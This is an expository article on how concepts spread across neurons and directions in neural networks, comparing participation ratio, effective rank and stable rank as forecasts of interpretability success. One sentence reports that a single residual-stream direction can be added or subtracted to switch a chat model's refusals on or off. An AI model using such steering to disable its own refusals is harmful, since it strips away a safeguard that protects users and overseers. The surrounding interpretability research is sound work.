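# Dimensionality of concepts in neural networks as a predictor of interpretability success

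## Distributed concepts and why their spread might matter for interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training produces a large collection of numbers, with no labels showing which ones are used for grammar, French, or the decision to refuse a request. A concept such as "this text is in French" may occupy one unit, one pattern across thousands of units, or several patterns at once. The concept's dimensionality is the number of independent patterns it occupies. Researchers can estimate this number before changing anything in the network, and some treat it as a sign of how simple the mechanism behind the concept is.

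*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists practical reasons to understand networks: monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in new situations. It describes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers break a network into parts and then ask what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it. How widely a concept is spread matters for both approaches.

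### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and each contains several attention heads working in parallel. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. In the simplest MLP layers, each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

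An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input position. A vector of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, so researchers speak of activation space and directions in it. The residual stream is the running vector in a transformer that every layer reads from and adds to. Each MLP neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's value, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* to treat neurons as ready-made steering tools.

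Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, along which its presence or strength varies. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect such directions. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a weighted sum measures how far a point lies along a direction. The next layer can therefore read a concept in one step if the concept has its own direction, but needs more steps if it does not.

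A concept's direction need not align with a neuron. Elhage and colleagues distinguish layers with a privileged basis from layers without one. An MLP layer has a privileged basis because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to align with individual neurons. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate the whole stream and apply the reverse rotation wherever a layer reads from it without changing the model's outputs.

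A second reason concepts don't line up with single neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. (A "feature" here is roughly a concept, but humans need not have a word for it.) A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

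When feature directions overlap, one active feature can distort the readout of another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calculates this error for directions arranged in a pentagon, where neighbors are 72° apart. If neighboring features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, a readout along direction 1 returns about 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. The network can tolerate this error as long as few features are active together.

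How much of a feature can be recovered also depends on the readout. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two on-off features in a single number, the first minus the second. A ReLU readout fails only when both features are on. If each is on 5% of the time, the ReLU readout recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. A poor linear readout therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

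### How researchers find and change concepts

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept off activations. In Levine's example, the unfinished sentence is "The keys on the table", and a linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activation at the last word to predict that the subject is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activation, but the network may not use it. Steering adds a vector to the activations to induce or strengthen a behavior. In this example, a steering vector for the plural would raise the probability of "are" relative to "is".

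Researchers ablate a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then record how the model's behavior changes. A standard test case is indirect object identification, in which a model has to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of an online framework for judging claims about network mechanisms, describes how researchers ablated attention heads one at a time in this task and measured the change in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces part of an activation with the value that part takes on a different input. For example, researchers might run a model on "The keys on the table" and patch in part of an activation from "The key on the table". If the model's prediction changes from "are" to "is", that part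 carries grammatical number in a form the model uses.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance; they inspect the learned features afterwards and describe what each responds to. Levine notes the ongoing concern that an SAE may impose a convenient new coordinate system instead of recovering features the original network uses.

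A circuit search looks for a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a behavior when the researcher sets the rest to uninformative values. The usual score is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behavior that the circuit recovers. The components can be attention heads or neurons, but *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) built circuits from interpretable features, arguing that heads and neurons respond to too many different things.

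These methods support claims of different strength, which Shi and colleagues rank on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can predict a feature from the activations better than a predictor that doesn't use them. A much higher one is that intervening on the feature changes behavior through the pathway the researcher proposed. The highest is that the explanation predicts behavior it was not fitted to.

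### Three senses of "distributed"

Researchers were already debating how widely concepts are spread across units in the 1980s. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted local codes, with one unit for each entity, with distributed codes, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Local codes are easy to understand and to build by hand. Hinton and colleagues argued that distributed codes generalize better (a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically predict the same of gorillas, if the two patterns overlap) and can be far more precise. The precision comes from coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a large zone of the space of possible stimuli, the zones overlap, and the set of active units identifies the stimulus. With *n* units and zones of radius *r* in a space of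 *k* dimensions, precision is proportional to *nr*ᵏ⁻¹, so doubling the radius makes a six-dimensional code 32 times as precise. The scheme works only when few stimuli are present at once, which is the same sparsity condition that superposition needs. They also thought that different modules handle different kinds of thing, with the distributed patterns inside the modules. The debate is still open. Anthropic (2023) moved from neurons to SAE features because single neurons did not seem to be natural units for human understanding, and in October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the evidence behind such moves had been misread and that most neurons are legible.

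Part of the trouble is that "distributed" has several meanings. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts that the philosopher Tim van Gelder had already distinguished several notions of distributed representation in 1991, including coarse coding. Three senses matter here.

A concept is distributed over neurons when a change in its value changes the activations of many neurons at once. It is distributed over directions when no single direction captures it and a full description needs two or more numbers. A behavior is distributed over components and layers when many heads or MLP layers, often at different depths, contribute to it. For example, the circuit for indirect object identification has 26 attention heads, according to Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*.

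The first two senses are easy to confuse, but a layer of four neurons can illustrate the difference. Suppose sentiment has the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) and formality has the direction (½, −½, ½, −½). Each direction has length 1, and the two are perpendicular. The activation is the sum of the two directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept.

| Sentiment | Formality | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
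|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Sentiment involves every neuron equally, so it is as distributed as possible by neuron count. Yet the activations in the first two rows lie on one straight line, and a single number is enough to specify a position on it. In the third row every neuron responds to both concepts, so a researcher who looked at neurons one by one would call them all mixed, but the concepts are still perfectly separable. Multiplying the last row by the sentiment direction, entry by entry, and adding the products gives 2. Doing the same with the formality direction gives 1. Shi and colleagues make the same point with two concepts on two neurons, where a 45° rotation makes both neurons respond to both concepts without destroying any information.

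In the first row, setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the sentiment reading only from 2 to 1.5 and shifts the formality reading, which should be 0, to −0.5. Subtracting the sentiment direction instead reduces sentiment to zero on every input and leaves formality unchanged.

A concept can also involve few neurons but need more than one dimension. Suppose the same layer represents the hour of the day as an angle on a circle in the plane of neurons 1 and 2, so that midnight is (1, 0, 0, 0), six in the morning is (0, 1, 0, 0) and noon is (−1, 0, 0, 0). No single direction can distinguish all the hours. Researchers at Anthropic wrote about such multidimensional features in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2024 and did not regard them as a threat to the field. They thought most methods could adapt as long as features still combine by addition.

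A concept's spread over components is another separate property. Twenty attention heads across ten layers can all write to the same direction of the residual stream, and a single head can write to dozens of directions.

### From dimensionality to a forecast

A forecast of where these methods work would save a good deal of effort. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose whole models toward work that can help safety soon, such as tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. A team with that agenda has to choose which behaviors to investigate and which tools to use. The argument that dimensionality could guide this choice has four premises, the last of which is also its practical conclusion.

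1. A dimensionality measure computed from activations shows how many directions a concept occupies.
2. Those directions are the ones the model uses.
3. Behaviors that use fewer directions run on smaller mechanisms.
4. So the measure, taken in advance, predicts where interpretability methods succeed.

For the calculation in Premise 1, a researcher collects activations on inputs across which the concept varies, then computes the variance along each principal direction (the perpendicular axes that capture the most variation, in order). The list of variances is called the spectrum. A measure such as the participation ratio summarizes the spectrum as a number of equally used directions. In the four-neuron layer, if only sentiment varies, the spectrum has one nonzero entry and the participation ratio is 1. If formality also varies, independently and by the same amount, the ratio is 2.

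Premise 2 is needed because a spectrum describes a layer's output, which could vary widely along a direction that no later component uses. Levine's caveat about probes also applies here, because a direction that predicts a concept may only correlate with what the network uses. Testing this requires an intervention such as activation patching.

Premise 3 rests on the idea that a behavior that depends on thirty numbers in combination involves more heads and neurons than a behavior that depends on one number, which needs only some components to write that number and others to read it. Refusal is the usual example of the simple case. Levine reports that Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream of several publicly released chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and that adding or subtracting this direction turns refusal on or off.

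Premise 4 makes the argument testable. Success can mean localization, which is identifying a small part of the network that carries a behavior, or it can mean reliable steering. "In advance" means before any intervention on the behavior. An auditor with a hundred behaviors to check would compute the measure for each, start with those that score low, and expect less success with those that score high.

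Few people state the whole chain of premises, but some work relies on parts of it. The Mechanistic Validity framework covers claims that a particular component of a model implements a particular computation. One of its instruments, *E08 — Participation Ratio*, computes the participation ratio of each attention head's outputs. It treats heads with a low ratio as single-feature detectors and heads with a high ratio as likely to perform "complex combinatorial operations". For a head with 64 output dimensions, a value of 1 to 3 indicates a simple projection or feature detector, 10 to 30 indicates a structured but non-trivial operation, and a value near 64 indicates that the head uses all its dimensions. This interpretation assumes that the variance of a head's outputs is a guide to the operation it performs, which is premise 2, and that few dimensions are a sign of a simple operation, which is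 close to premise 3. The framework uses other instruments to study what the active dimensions encode.

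## Participation ratio, effective rank and stable rank

Premise 1 requires a count of directions, but a spectrum is a list of hundreds or thousands of variances. Researchers reduce this list to a single number in several ways, and two common formulas gave about 42 and 1.9 for the same layer of one network. Saying that a concept has "two dimensions" therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula produced the number.

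### From activations to a spectrum

The spectrum comes from the covariance matrix of a layer's activations. Given *n* activation vectors of *d* numbers each, a researcher centers them by subtracting their average. Then, for every pair of neurons, the researcher multiplies the two centered values on each input and averages the products over all inputs. These averages form the *d* × *d* covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance, and the other entries show which neurons rise and fall together.

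The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal directions, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ … are the variances along them. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so dividing each by the total gives shares *p*ᵢ that add up to 1. Most of the measures below use only these shares, so rotating the activation space or scaling all activations by the same factor does not change them.

Some researchers use the singular values σᵢ of the centered activation matrix. Each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is a squared singular value divided by *n*. The result depends heavily on whether a formula uses the singular values or their squares.

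The ordinary rank is the number of eigenvalues above zero. It is nearly useless for real activations, because a little noise in every direction makes every eigenvalue positive. The other measures are meant to count only the directions that matter, and they differ in how they discount small eigenvalues.

### The measures and their origins

The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², or equivalently 1 / Σ*p*ᵢ². If *k* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is *k*. If one of the *k* then shrinks, the ratio falls gradually from *k* toward *k* − 1, so *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls it "softer" than the rank. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, the rank divided by 1 + (*s*/μ)², where μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the nonzero eigenvalues. The more uneven these eigenvalues are, the further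 the ratio falls below the rank.

The participation ratio comes from the physics of vibrations. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Bell and Dean, who computed how the atoms in silica glass move in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica* (1970). There the shares belong to atoms instead of directions, so the count is high when many atoms take an equal part in a vibration and 1 when only one atom moves. Bell and Dean found that vibrations in glass are generally less spread out than those in a perfect crystal, and tend to be most localized at high frequencies and near the edges of frequency bands. Physicists still use the reciprocal of the ratio to tell whether a quantum state spreads over a whole system or sits on a few sites. According to *Differential Functionalism*, Litwin-Kumar and colleagues used the same formula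 in 2017 to define the dimension of a neural representation. They found that this dimension peaks at about the number of connections per cell that anatomists observe in parts of the cerebellum and the fruit fly brain.

Effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), wanted to adjust a set of parameters until a matrix lost rank, but standard optimization methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, and rank jumps between integers. They replaced it with the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ*p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ). Entropy is highest when all shares are equal and zero when one share is 1, so effective rank runs from 1 up to the ordinary rank. One of their examples is a 4 × 4 matrix with a correlation parameter ρ. At ρ = 0 its effective rank is 4. At ρ = 0.5 the effective rank is about 3.1, while the ordinary rank is still 4. (The name RankMe,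 common in work on training, refers to the same kind of quantity.)

Roy and Vetterli also interpreted effective rank using a 1960 result by Campbell. Multiplying the components of *R* independent random vectors, each with *M* components, in every combination that takes one from each vector gives *M*ᴿ coefficients. As *R* grows, the number of coefficients needed for an accurate approximation approaches the effective rank to the power *R*. Effective rank is thus the average number of significant coefficients per vector.

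Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, Σλᵢ / λ₁. The name comes from matrix analysis, but in the psychology tutorial *Effective Dimensionality*, Del Giudice (2020) attributes the ratio to Kirkpatrick, who proposed it in 2009 as a measure of dimensionality.

A cruder measure from principal component analysis is the number of eigenvalues, starting with the largest, needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, usually 80% or 90%. Del Giudice calls such rules "simple and often arbitrary", and the count can change sharply when the threshold moves slightly.

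The power-law exponent α measures how quickly the variance falls off. In many spectra the eigenvalues shrink roughly as λᵢ ∝ *i*^(−α), which is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes, and researchers estimate α by fitting that line. A large α means the first few directions hold most of the variance. The exponent isn't a count of directions, and it depends on which part of the spectrum researchers fit.

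### One family, in a fixed order

Stable rank, participation ratio, effective rank and ordinary rank all belong to one family. In 1961 Rényi generalized Shannon's entropy with a parameter *q*, the order:

*H*(*q*) = log(Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*) / (1 − *q*)

The exponential of *H*(*q*) is a number of directions. At order 0, every nonzero *p*ᵢ counts as 1, so the result is the rank. As *q* approaches 1, *H*(*q*) approaches Shannon's entropy, and its exponential approaches the effective rank. At order 2, the result is 1 / Σ*p*ᵢ², the participation ratio. As *q* approaches infinity, only the largest share matters, and the result approaches 1/*p*₁, the stable rank. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) covers orders 1, 2 and infinity for weight matrices. Ecologists use the same exponentials, called Hill numbers, to count the species in a community, as Leinster explains in *Entropy and Diversity*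 (2020). *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) interprets the two extremes in ecological terms, where order 0 counts a rare species as much as any other and order infinity ignores all but the dominant one.

The four measures always come in the same order, which can be shown by computing each from the directions' shares of the variance. A direction with a 1% share would be one of 100 if the variance were spread evenly, so its share implies 100 directions. In general, a share *p*ᵢ implies 1/*p*ᵢ directions. When these implied numbers are weighted by the shares, their arithmetic average is the rank, their geometric average is the effective rank, and their harmonic average is the participation ratio. The smallest implied number is the stable rank. The arithmetic average is never below the geometric, the geometric is never below the harmonic, and the harmonic is never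 below the smallest value. All four measures are equal only when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

Suppose a layer has one eigenvalue of 90 and ten eigenvalues of 1. The large direction has a 0.9 share of the eigenvalue total, and the reciprocal of that share implies 1.11 directions. Each small direction has a share of 0.01, which implies 100 directions. The ten small directions have a combined weight of 0.1.

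| Order | Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | Stable rank | smaller of 1.11 and 100 | 1.11 |
| 2 | Participation ratio | 1 / (0.9/1.11 + 0.1/100) | 1.23 |
| 1 | Effective rank | 1.11^0.9 × 100^0.1 | 1.74 |
| 0 | Rank | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 100 | 11 |

The number of components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance has no fixed place in this order. In this example, it is 1 at a threshold of 90%, 6 at 95% and 10 at 99%.

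### Which part of the spectrum each measure depends on

Changing one part of the example at a time shows what each measure responds to.

| Spectrum | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 90, ten of 1 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.74 | 11 |
| One of 90, a hundred of 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.19 | 101 |
| Two of 45, ten of 1 | 2.22 | 2.46 | 3.25 | 12 |

In the middle row, the same 10% of the variance is spread over ten times as many directions. Stable rank doesn't change and the participation ratio barely does, while effective rank rises by a quarter. In the bottom row, the large direction splits in two, which doubles the participation ratio even though the rank rises by only 1. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses this difference to study feed-forward (MLP) layers. It reports the participation ratio as a "hard" rank sensitive to dominant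 peaks and the entropy-based measure as a "soft" rank sensitive to the tail.

These measures differ most for spectra with long tails, and no single one of them gives a layer's true dimensionality. For 1,000 eigenvalues that follow a power law with α = 1, the stable rank is 7.5, the participation ratio is 34, the effective rank is about 180, and more than 470 components are needed to reach 90% of the variance. With α = 2, the corresponding values are 1.6, 2.5, 5.1 and 6.

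Which measure to use depends on whether overestimating or underestimating the dimensionality would do more harm. Del Giudice recommends effective rank for general use and the participation ratio as a cautious lower estimate, and finds stable rank too insensitive for most purposes. *BenchScope* (2026), which counts the independent abilities that a set of AI benchmarks measures, prefers the participation ratio because overstating the number would give false confidence in the benchmarks' breadth. The choice is less obvious for forecasting interpretability success. A long tail of weaker directions may not matter to a researcher who wants to steer along one dominant direction, but it may contain part of a behavior that another researcher is trying to explain in full.

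None of these numbers determines a shape, either. Del Giudice gives the example of a cigar-like ellipsoid in three dimensions that has an effective rank of exactly 2 but looks nothing like a flat disc. A flattened ellipsoid with an effective rank of 2.5 looks more like a disc.

### A disagreement on real data

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured both quantities in every block of TabPFNv2, a 12-block transformer that reads a table of labeled rows and predicts the labels of new ones. They also trained a linear probe at each block to predict the class label. The values below are averages over 49 data sets.

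| Block | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.4 | 2.53 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 1.87 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 16.2 | 1.99 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 22.8 | 2.80 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 25.2 | 3.25 | 0.60 |

At block 1, a reader could conclude that the model uses about 42 directions based on the effective rank, or about two based on the participation ratio of 1.87. A participation ratio of 1.87 means that one direction has between 53% and 73% of the variance. The rest can be spread over many small directions, which raise the effective rank but hardly affect the participation ratio.

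The measures also show different trends. The effective rank rises from block 0 to block 1, while the participation ratio falls. Over the whole network, the effective rank drops from 40 to 25, which suggests that the model compresses its data. The participation ratio climbs to its highest value at the last block, which suggests the opposite. The only feature the two measures share is a bottleneck at block 2.

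Part of the gap probably comes from mismatched formulas. Biloš and colleagues define both measures on squared singular values. Under those definitions, a spectrum with a participation ratio of 1.87 cannot have an effective rank above about 14, even with 2,000 directions available. Averaging over data sets with very different spectra could raise that limit only to about 34. A value of 42 is possible if the effective-rank column uses unsquared singular values, which is the most likely explanation.

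Such mismatches are easy to make because Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank for any matrix. In the worked example, their formula gives 1.74 for the covariance matrix but about 6.5 for the matrix of centered activations. The singular values of the activations are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, and taking square roots shrinks the large direction relative to the small ones. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses unsquared singular values to measure the residual stream. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, also use them to compute the participation ratio of a regression matrix. That convention would raise the participation ratio in the worked example from 1.23 to 3.8.

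Papers also use these names for different formulas, so their values are comparable only if the formulas match. *Differential Functionalism* uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) defines "stable rank" as Σλᵢ² / λ₁², which would be 1.001 in the worked example instead of 1.11.

Schaeffer and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they computed the effective rank and the participation ratio from the same covariance eigenvalues. They asked 15 language models to write metaphors about twelve topics, sampling each model 50 times per topic, and turned every response into a vector with an embedding model. For the pooled responses on a topic, the effective rank averaged 43.7 and the participation ratio 13.8, while reaching 90% of the variance took 60 to 110 components. The choice of measure alone could therefore change the estimated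 dimensionality by a factor of three or more.

### What every spectral measure leaves out

A spectrum describes all the variance in a layer but does not identify which concepts produce it. In a language model, that variance may reflect the topic, the grammar, the position in the text and much else. If the concept of interest occupied one of the ten small directions in the worked example, removing that direction would lower the participation ratio only from 1.23 to 1.21.

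A spectrum can even miss a concept that is easy to read by other means. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how seven language models represent the time horizon of a plan, in prompts with horizons from one day to 500 years. They trained a probe to tell short horizons from long ones. The average activation for each horizon moved along the probe's direction in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon, with a mean R² above 0.90 in every model. Comparing the spectra of short-horizon and long-horizon prompts might not have revealed this direction. If a concept shifts every activation in a set by the same vector, subtracting the average removes the shift, so it doesn't affect the set's spectrum.

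A measure can also change without a change in content. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank from 43.7 to 120.2 and the participation ratio from 13.8 to 44.8. When another language model labeled the main idea in each response, the effective number of ideas went from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that was not statistically significant. Much of the new variance may have come from wording. They also found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics, with 80.5% of the responses comparing it to a river, but ranked among the highest on both spectral measures. The responses differed only slightly, but in many directions, and measures that use only shares of variance don't reflect the size of the differences.

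*Style or Content?* (2026) reports a similar failure in classifiers of writing style. Both spectral measures stayed near 1 regardless of how the training data varied, while a separate test showed large changes in how much of the text's content one could recover from the same activations.

Low measured dimensionality can be a sign of a broken model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) included several training runs that failed to converge. Averaged over the first five layers, the successful runs had participation ratios of 98 to 107, and the failed ones had 30 to 46. Two failed runs collapsed at a single layer to 2.2 and 1.1 directions out of 768. An auditor who looked for low-dimensional layers would therefore have ranked the failed runs above the successful ones. Every failed run also scored as more legible than every successful one, because a collapsed representation has less variety to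 predict.

Premise 1 therefore doesn't hold for a spectrum computed over a layer's ordinary activations. It requires inputs that vary only the concept, or a way to average out other variation, so the result depends on the choice of inputs. If a researcher averages the activations for French texts and for English texts, the two averages lie on a straight line, so language appears one-dimensional however the model represents it. Averages for *k* values of a concept can span at most *k* − 1 directions. Using more values raises that limit, but these measures count only straight directions, so a concept that lies on a curve can register as several dimensions where a nearest-neighbor estimate would find one. Using too few inputs also biases the count downward.

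## How many neurons carry a concept

Rotating the activation space can change the number of neurons that carry a concept, because the neurons are the axes, whereas the spectral measures stay the same. In the four-neuron layer described earlier, the sentiment direction (½, ½, ½, ½) involves all four neurons. A rotation could turn it into (1, 0, 0, 0), which involves only one, but it would still be a single direction. The number of neurons is therefore separate from the number of directions and can't serve as the count needed for premise 1. It is relevant to premise 3, because neurons are among the parts that make up a mechanism.

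### Where the axes matter

A neuron count is informative only where the choice of axes affects what the network computes. It does in an MLP layer, because applying the ReLU along different axes gives different outputs. For example, if two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), the ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45° to (√2, 0), the ReLU leaves them unchanged because neither is negative, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

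The residual stream has no such privileged basis, so its coordinates are mostly arbitrary, although papers often call them neurons too. They aren't completely arbitrary because Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales the update to each weight separately, which makes its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. In many transformers, a few coordinates also develop unusually large values.

Most current language models have gated MLP neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth variant of the ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often study them separately.

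### The participation ratio of a concept vector

The participation ratio can also measure how evenly a single vector uses its coordinates. The squared coordinates take the place of the eigenvalues:

PR(*v*) = (Σ*v*ᵢ²)² / Σ*v*ᵢ⁴

For a vector of length 1, the ratio is 1 / Σ*v*ᵢ⁴. The sentiment direction has four coordinates of ½, whose fourth powers add up to ¼, so its ratio is 4. For (1, 0, 0, 0) the ratio is 1.

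A random direction does not reach the maximum ratio, because its coordinates are unequal. In *d* dimensions, its coordinates can be drawn as *d* independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their squares average 1 and their fourth powers average 3, so the squares add up to about *d* and the fourth powers to about 3*d*. The ratio is therefore about *d*² / 3*d*, or *d*/3. In 4,096 dimensions this is about 1,365, and roughly 95% of random directions fall within 70 of it. A concept with a ratio of 1,300 is within the range expected by chance, so the ratio is not evidence that the network learned to spread the concept across neurons.

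In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed this ratio for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. For each concept, two language models wrote 1,000 stories that express it and 1,000 matched stories that express its opposite (for honesty, deception). The concept vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The vectors come from three families of models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Scherbakov and colleagues took the median ratio over all concepts at each layer. At the middle layers, where they probe and steer, this median is in the hundreds for every family.

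That is well below the random baseline, which is about 1,365 for two of the families and about 1,195 for Gemma, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions. But the coordinates belong to the residual stream, so the result does not mean that hundreds of MLP neurons carry each concept. One unusually large coordinate could also produce a value in the hundreds, even if the rest of the vector is spread across all the others. If a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has 5% of its squared length moved onto one coordinate, its ratio drops from 1,365 to about 316, although the other 4,095 coordinates still hold about 95% of the squared length. At 10%, the ratio is about 94.

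These concept vectors typically use hundreds of coordinates each, but the 1,036 vectors from one model together lie mostly along a few dozen directions. Scherbakov and colleagues stacked them and found that the participation ratio of the set's spectrum was 10.3. Four directions contain half of the total squared length, and 46 contain 90%. The strongest direction runs roughly from good to bad, with earning trust near one end and exploitation near the other. The spread over coordinates did not prevent steering. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency, the vectors averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 at the best settings for each model.

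### Sparse probing

The participation ratio describes how a vector distributes its weight, which can be very different from how many neurons it takes to read the concept. Sparse probing measures that number. Researchers train linear probes that may use only *k* neurons, for increasing values of *k*, and note where accuracy stops improving. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five neurons out of 10,000, so they usually begin by ranking the neurons by how well each one separates examples with the concept from examples without it.

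In the four-neuron layer, if only sentiment varies, any one neuron is enough to read it perfectly, even though the participation ratio is 4. If formality also varies, independently and by the same amount, one neuron recovers only half the variance in sentiment. Neurons 1 and 2 together recover all of it, because formality raises one by as much as it lowers the other and so cancels in their sum. The number of neurons needed therefore depends on both the concept and what else varies in the data.

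In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to look for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features required combinations of neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. In middle layers, some higher-level features, such as the language of a text, appeared to have dedicated neurons. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the effect of size varied by feature. Some features gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, some split into finer features, and others hardly changed. Like all probes, sparse probes do not test premise 2.

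### The 2026 dispute over clean neurons

When researchers turned from neurons to SAE features in 2023, the evidence suggested that few neurons were interpretable. Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

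Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives very different numbers for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many neurons that looked like mixtures had started with one concept and expanded to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that the network had combined unrelated things.

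Part of the argument comes from InceptionV1, the image model with the classic example of a neuron for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata also found that, across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. The superposition account instead predicts that a network short of neurons will store unrelated concepts together.

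Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate is rough. It depends on how weak an activation must be before a researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one function. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him, and raters might disagree about whether these responses reflect one function or several.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at outputs. A neuron always writes the same vector, up to sign and strength, so its effect can be much more uniform than the inputs that activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote the Gospel of John. The prompts are on unrelated topics, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in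 both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This difference between inputs and outputs explains some of the disagreement. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, assumes that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns. Its method separates those patterns before describing them, and in three open models the resulting descriptions matched the neurons' activations better than single-pass descriptions did. A neuron like the one for "John", which has several input patterns and one effect, would fit both accounts.

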